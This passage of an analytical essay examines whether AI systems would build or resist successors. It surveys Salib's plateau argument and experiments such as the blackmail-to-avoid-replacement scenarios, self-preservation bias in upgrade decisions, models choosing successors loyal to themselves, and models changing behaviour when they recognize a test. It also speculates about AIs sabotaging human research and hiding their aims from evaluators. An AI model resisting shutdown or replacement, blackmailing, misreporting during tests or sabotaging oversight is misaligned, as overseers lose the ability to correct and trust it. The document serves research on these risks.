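| 5. Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves itself as far as possible once it can | High |
| 6. Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves itself as far as possible once it can | High |

The different ratings for the fourth and fifth orders are hard to justify. In both, the AI recognizes the risk and solves alignment before it gains the ability to improve itself, so it has no reason to hesitate. Salib rates the fourth order as safer because the AI has to solve both problems before any improvement has made it more capable, but that is also true of the fifth.

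The table also leaves out what happens to the first AI's goal. In the first two orders, the AI improves itself for a while before it can align anything, so its goal may change several times. When it solves alignment, it will preserve whatever goal it has by then. One reader raised a similar objection to the "moderate" rating, arguing that an AI that improved itself for two years before recognizing the risk might already be about as dangerous as one that never paused.

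### Why Salib expects a plateau

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely. He assumes that AIs usually solve easier problems before harder ones, and he ranks recognizing the risk as the easiest of the three, followed by self-improvement and then alignment. His main argument is that each harder task includes most of an easier one:

- To solve alignment, an AI has to recognize the danger of a misaligned system and then find a way to avoid it.
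- To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to know what its goals are and understand that a more capable agent could find unexpected ways to achieve them. An AI that knows this much can nearly see the risk already. It also needs to know that it is an AI and to be good enough at machine learning to go beyond the best existing systems.
- An AI that is capable and aligned is one rare kind of capable AI. Anyone looking for a way to build it will probably discover many ways to build unaligned ones first.

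He finds the same ranking among people and current models. Many people know the basic danger from *Terminator 2*, but only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but in 2024 it didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. Laboratories have since given their models a growing part in that research, and alignment remains unsolved, so the order of events so far fits his ranking.

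This ranking leads him to predict that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level ability. An AI waiting at that level would have no great advantage over people in solving alignment, so people might solve it first. They could then align existing AIs with human interests, and any later self-improvement would preserve that alignment.

The weakest part of the ranking is the claim that an AI must understand the risk before it can improve itself. Salib himself describes a narrow system that would be as good at improving AI as a chess program is at chess, without being aware of its situation. He calls this possibility extremely dangerous and wants significant safety resources spent on preventing it, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement because people would direct the work.

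In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib gave another example. Developers might run short of text to train their next models, and existing models could write more. A model could therefore help produce a better one without being an elite computer scientist. If many improvements are like this, self-improvement is easier than his ranking implies, and the first order becomes more likely.

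An AI can explain why a successor might have the wrong goal without caring whether its own goal survives, so it may not act on the risk. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* leaves open whether an AI would start to care as soon as it understood its own situation, or only after its abilities had far surpassed people's and its goals had drifted into a stable form. The post's author added in a comment that some AIs might be willing to risk a change in their goals, much as people differ over whether they would accept having their desires rewired.

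### If the ranking is wrong

Salib argues that most worlds where his ranking is wrong would also be fairly safe. The fourth, fifth and sixth orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should be close to solving alignment too.

The second, fifth and sixth orders would be likely only if alignment were easier than recognizing the risk. AIs would then have to become aligned without anyone trying to align them, perhaps once they reached a certain level of ability. They might adopt their creators' goals, though Salib can't think of a mechanism for this, and it would be bad for people if those creators were misaligned AIs. Or they might all discover the same moral truths, which would be good for people if those truths matched human values.

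The first order would be likely if self-improvement were easier than recognizing the risk. He still rates only this case as moderately or highly dangerous. Even then, he expects the AI to stop early, since nearly every human can understand the risk.

This reassurance depends on alignment being a single problem, equally hard for people and for AIs. But an AI only needs to make a successor share its own goal, while people need to make an AI share theirs. The forum post about AIs and their goals suggests that the AI's version is probably easier, so the AI might solve it long before people solve theirs. One reason, given by a commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, is that two machine-learning processes probably produce minds more alike than a human mind and a machine-learned one. A successor might then drift towards goals like the original's without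 much effort from the original.

If that is right, the fourth order could be the normal one even while people were far from solving their own alignment problem. An AI would recognize the risk, solve successor alignment and then improve itself without delay. The original could safely accept replacement, since *p* would be close to 1, but people would lose the main restraint on the AI.

Salib concedes part of this. Rozenshtein suggested that once AIs had solved alignment, people presumably would have too. Salib answered that an AI slightly smarter than people might solve it faster. He offered "no guarantees" and claimed only that we shouldn't expect immediate self-improvement by default. Rozenshtein also joked that the next models might learn about the risk from the paper, if it ended up in their training data.

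An AI could still make safer improvements while it waits, such as moving to faster hardware. One commenter on the forum version of Salib's paper imagined being a simulated brain. They would start with faster hardware and add a calculator or a search engine, but would hesitate to change the algorithms behind their own thinking. The safe changes would give them practice and might make them clever enough to prove that a more fundamental change was safe. An AI that improved this way could solve successor alignment much sooner than one that stayed at its starting level.

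A commenter on the post about AIs and their goals likewise expected an AI to choose slower methods, such as learning and buying hardware, over creating new versions of itself, so its capabilities would rise more gradually. The commenter thought such an AI would have less interest in turning against people early and more interest in doing so late, after it had become an essential part of society.

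The same post considers whether a waiting AI might ask people for help. The two sides could work on alignment together and agree that each would get some of what it wanted in the future. The author thinks this is probably a terrible idea, because neither side could easily trust the other and an AI might pretend to need help to win people's confidence. If the AI's own alignment problem was the easier one, it could get its solution first and then have little reason to keep the agreement.

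### The risk of waiting too long

Waiting is attractive only if the original expects to survive the wait. Suppose waiting could raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, making replacement worth 270 paperclips. Coexistence now, with an even chance of stopping a bad successor, is worth 165. Ignoring what the original makes in the meantime, it should wait if its chance of losing everything first is below about 39%. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival destroys it or its owners switch it off, it should wait at most four years. If the chance is 30%, it should wait at most one.

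Salib treats the retirement of old models as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. Retirement could also give an AI a reason to build a successor it doesn't trust. If the original expects its owners to switch it off tomorrow and leave nobody making paperclips, staying as it is yields nothing instead of 100, while a successor with only a 10% chance of sharing the goal would be worth 30.

The reader who would test improvements on copies made a similar choice in a thought experiment about creating a child with all of the reader's knowledge and roughly the reader's values, but enough intelligence to kill everyone. The reader would create the child if the alternative was the destruction of everything they cared about. An original whose owners planned to replace it with another paperclip maker would have less reason to take such a risk, as long as it didn't insist on making the paperclips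 itself.

Pressure can also come from AIs that hesitate less. One critic imagined 100 AI agents, of which 99 refuse to build a more capable successor and one builds it, either because it doesn't care whether the successor shares its goal or because it wrongly believes that it will. Another participant replied that an agent with goals would rarely be indifferent to whether its successor pursued them. Even if so, an agent that cares could still build an unsafe successor by mistake. If each AI independently has a 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does so is 40% among 10 AIs and over 99% among 100.

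The careless AIs would often lose their own goals, but their successors could still outgrow the careful AIs. Suppose a cautious AI doubles its resources every two years and a reckless line of successors doubles its resources every year. If they start with equal resources, the cautious AI has about 3% of the combined total after ten years. A commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* described this as a trade-off between rapid growth and stable values. The commenter thought that if AIs could settle space before learning to keep their values stable, it might be difficult to stop the spread of AIs that valued the fastest possible expansion.

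Salib answers that the AIs could agree not to build successors, at least while there were only a few of them. He accepts that they would lose this advantage if people kept producing such AIs until there were too many to coordinate. The AIs might then sabotage human research, including any work that could produce AIs unable to see the risk for themselves.

One commenter replied that this "hardly seems a stable state of affairs" and asked what would happen afterwards. The AIs would have to keep succeeding for as long as alignment remained unsolved. With 30 laboratories and a 99% chance of holding back each one in any given year, the AIs would have a 74% chance of holding back all of them for one year, but only a 22% chance for five years. People who discovered the sabotage would also have a strong reason to shut the AIs down, an outcome the AIs were trying to avoid.

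An AI may not get to decide whether to build a successor. Salib told Rozenshtein that the leading laboratories were deliberately building systems that would be good at improving AI. A model used this way contributes to its successor because its makers assign it the work. If it refused, they could give the work to another model or retrain it, which might change the goal it was trying to protect.

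## How language models act towards their successors

Current language models don't decide whether to build a successor, so researchers describe a situation to a model and record what it does. The model may learn that a newer system is about to replace it, or have to choose how to configure the next system. No successor exists in these tests, and the model might act differently if it controlled real servers.

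The most useful tests vary the successor's goals. A model that objects to a replacement with different goals, but accepts one that shares its own, behaves like an agent protecting a goal. If it objects to both, it behaves as if it were protecting itself, or as if its goal referred to the model itself.

### Blackmail to prevent replacement

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

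The programmer Simon Willison quotes results from the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, though the increase can be at most 16 percentage points because the rate was already 84%.

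A model that cared only about its values and believed the emails should have welcomed the replacement, so the result looks more like self-protection than goal protection. But Opus 4 may have doubted the emails, just as an original agent might doubt its successor's promises. It may also have chosen blackmail because that is an obvious next event in a story with an imminent shutdown and a secret affair. According to Fortune, Anthropic found that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any.

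In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave a similar scenario to models from several companies. The table combines blackmail rates from The Decoder and the news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
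| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

According to the news report, blackmail became less common, but didn't disappear, when the replacement had the same goals as the current model, so a difference in goals can't explain all of the behaviour. In a version where the model could cause an executive's death, DeepSeek-R1 chose to do so in 94% of runs, according to LawAI, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that always accepted replacement.

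Newer Claude models no longer resort to blackmail in these tests. Claw Times, a news site, reports that Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's values, stories about admirable AI systems and examples of difficult advice. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in early experiments, and further training brought a perfect score. The training also improved results on tests the model had never seen, which suggests that the model learned more than how to pass one scenario. A model that stops using blackmail could still prefer a successor that shares its goals.

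### Accepting shutdown when the goal continues

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's attitude to replacement depends on what it takes itself to be. They trained several versions of five open-weight models, using 1,200 short dialogues to teach each version that "I" referred to one thing, such as its weights, its running process or its goal. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions.

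The researchers then asked each version to approve a plan to shut it down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. The other system was either identical or from a different model series with a different objective. The table shows average approval rates.

| What the model had learned that it was | Identical replacement | Unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% |
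| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its stable preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |

A model that had learned to identify with its goal nearly always accepted shutdown when an identical system would carry on. An original agent with an impartial goal should likewise accept shutdown when a successor it trusts would take over. A model that identified with its running process usually refused, whichever system would replace it, because that process would end either way.

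The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because the identical replacement also had the same weights, memories and preferences. The models that identified with their goals also approved an unrelated replacement about half the time, even though it had a different objective. The averages for untrained models don't describe a typical model either. Gemma always approved the identical replacement, while gpt-oss gave an answer in only a minority of runs and never approved it in those.

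In another test, the models could approve or refuse a change from their current objective to one that would meet the team's requirements equally well. Hao and Ho report that training models to identify with a goal made them 8 percentage points more likely to refuse. But the refusal rates they list for individual models average about 69% both with and without that training. Refusal is also weak evidence that a model wants to protect its goal, since a cautious administrator might reject any unexplained change to a working system.

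In the test closest to coexistence, models could approve an exact copy of themselves that would run elsewhere while they continued unchanged. The copy would bring no practical benefit, because another system was already doing the work there. Untrained models approved in 15% of answers, and models that identified with their goals approved in 43%. Approval rose in four of the five models but fell from 69% to 3% in Gemma. A copy is no more capable than the original, so approving one doesn't require a model to accept the main risk of building a successor.

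### Judging an upgrade from both sides

A model might oppose its replacement because upgrading isn't worth the trouble. To separate that judgement from self-interest, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, presented each decision to the model twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed replacement. Both versions gave the same test scores for the two systems, with the replacement's average up to five percentage points higher.

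One study had 23 language models play both an old AI system and its proposed replacement. It measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but recommended the upgrade when playing the new one. This "self-preservation rate" was above 40% for 13 of the models. It was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models playing the old system often invented drawbacks of switching, which they dismissed when playing the replacement.

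A model that was only playing a part could produce the same pattern. A lawyer who argued for whichever side hired them would score 100% without any stake in the result. Migliarini and colleagues therefore also asked the models to judge as outsiders. In that role, the models often kept the old system when the improvement was small, so some reluctance to upgrade was reasonable. But in the models with the highest rates, the answers given as the old system differed most from those given as an outsider. The bias was therefore in the role facing replacement, but this doesn't show whether the model was defending itself or acting the role.

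The scenarios compare the two systems' performance and don't specify the successor's goals, but some make the systems more closely related by describing the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. With that description, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% for a Qwen model, and from 33.2% to 16.7% for a version of that model trained to reason at length. The second drop is less certain because that version's original rate varied by about 15 points between runs.

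Models also favoured their own product lines in trials that used real names and published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing itself, accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. A model might expect a successor from the same line to share its goals, though it might also reason that staying with one supplier is easier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including some with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect a general tendency to accept replacement, which would protect its goals poorly.

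### Choosing a successor's loyalties

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) includes a question about successors in a set of 4,174 questions. The model has to design its successor, and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI called Agent-4 has to work out how to align Agent-5 to itself.

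The disloyal option also involves misleading the people who evaluate the successor. A model may reject it because of the deception, and might still choose a successor loyal to itself if it could do so openly. The main results combine thousands of questions on subjects such as deception, flattery and seeking power, so they don't include a separate rate for the successor question.

Hao and Ho gave their models more direct control. In one scenario, a model has nearly finished building a more capable successor, which has no specific objective yet. The model will then retire, with a backup kept. It chooses whether the successor should see itself as a continuation of the model, as a separate system that puts its predecessor's instructions first, or as a separate system that takes instructions from the operator, the organization running it.

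| What the model had learned that it was | Continuation | Obeys the old model | Obeys the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its stable preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |

Hao and Ho's scenario lets the model choose whether its successor will be its continuation. Models often chose this, and Hao and Ho conclude that they did so against the operator's instruction, but the scenario contains no such instruction. A successor that sees itself as the model's continuation also won't necessarily have the same goal. Choosing a successor that obeys the old model is clearer evidence of a wish to keep control, but models did this much less often.

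In a second scenario, the old model keeps no backup and decides whether its successor will share its goal or preferences. Untrained models passed on their own preferences in 98% of answers, but they also preserved an unrelated system's preferences in 97% of answers when the researchers asked them to configure that system's successor. Passing on their own preferences therefore may not contradict their deference to the operator in the first scenario.

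The models that identified with their goals gave similar results. Hao and Ho tested three models with both their own goal and an unrelated system's goal. These models passed on their own goal in 97% of answers and the unrelated system's goal in 93%. If they were mainly trying to preserve their own goals, they should have passed on the other system's goal much less often. Most of this behaviour therefore looks like a preference for leaving settings unchanged.

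The models could also decide how much of a successor's training data would teach each idea of what "I" means. They increased the share for their own idea in 67% to 88% of answers. Even models that identified with a running process did so 69% of the time, although no successor could continue that process. The models may have chosen the description their own training had made familiar.

### Stories about AI in the training data

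A model's answer may repeat writing about AI from its training data. Tice and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models, far smaller than the leading ones, from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The others learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

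The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option. The questions came from articles or textbooks, and the researchers produced matching synthetic documents only for the article questions. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. For the last column, the researchers also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
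|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only near the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect on the models' answers, even to questions that none of the documents matched. So a model that chooses a successor loyal to itself might be following a familiar plot, without having a settled goal to pass on. The answer is still a concern, because a model could follow the same plot if it had real control over a successor.

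The effect of bad examples depended on when the researchers added them. When they were added throughout training, the model chose the misaligned option less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text, but it chose that option more often when they were added near the end. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

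Choosing between two written options is also much easier than building a successor. These models were too small to do long tasks with tools, so the experiment measured their inclinations but couldn't show whether they would act on them.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may change its answers to suit its examiners. Migliarini and colleagues told two Qwen models that they were being evaluated. The self-preservation rate barely changed for one version but fell from 33.2% to 19.7% for the version trained to reason at length. The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied between runs, but some of the model's written reasoning also showed that it had recognized a test of self-preservation.

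When Migliarini and colleagues let one of OpenAI's open-weight models reason for longer, its rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9%. This drop is encouraging if longer reasoning helped the model compare the two systems fairly, but it may have helped the model work out the purpose of the question. The researchers leave both explanations open. An AI that wanted to influence its successor would have a reason to hide that wish during a test, so a low score is less reassuring from a model that recognizes tests.

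### Models that already help build other models

Language models already help produce later ones, including by writing training data and evaluating the results. In the experiments above, Tice and colleagues used six models to write nearly 15 million synthetic documents for training others. Hao and Ho used Claude models to write and check their training dialogues, and another to help design the scenarios and write the training code.

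Developers also use models to test models. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure its capabilities. A model that helped evaluate its successor could likewise favour a candidate that shared its goals.

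Anthropic has tested whether Claude models rate a conversation more favourably when they believe that Claude wrote it, which bears indirectly on how they would treat a successor. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 gave Claude less than 0.2 extra points on a ten-point scale. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. A low score is mildly reassuring about models as judges, but the test measures favouritism towards a familiar name, not towards a successor with a particular goal.

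Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 more often prioritizes having its views heard, for example by being consulted on its successor's development. A model might ask for this because it wants to pass on its goals or simply because it thinks its advice would be useful, but in either case asking openly leaves the decision with Anthropic.

A model could influence its successor without requesting anything, because traits can pass between models through training data that contains no mention of them. People still direct the building of successors, so a model's cooperation doesn't count against Salib's prediction that AIs free to choose would wait.
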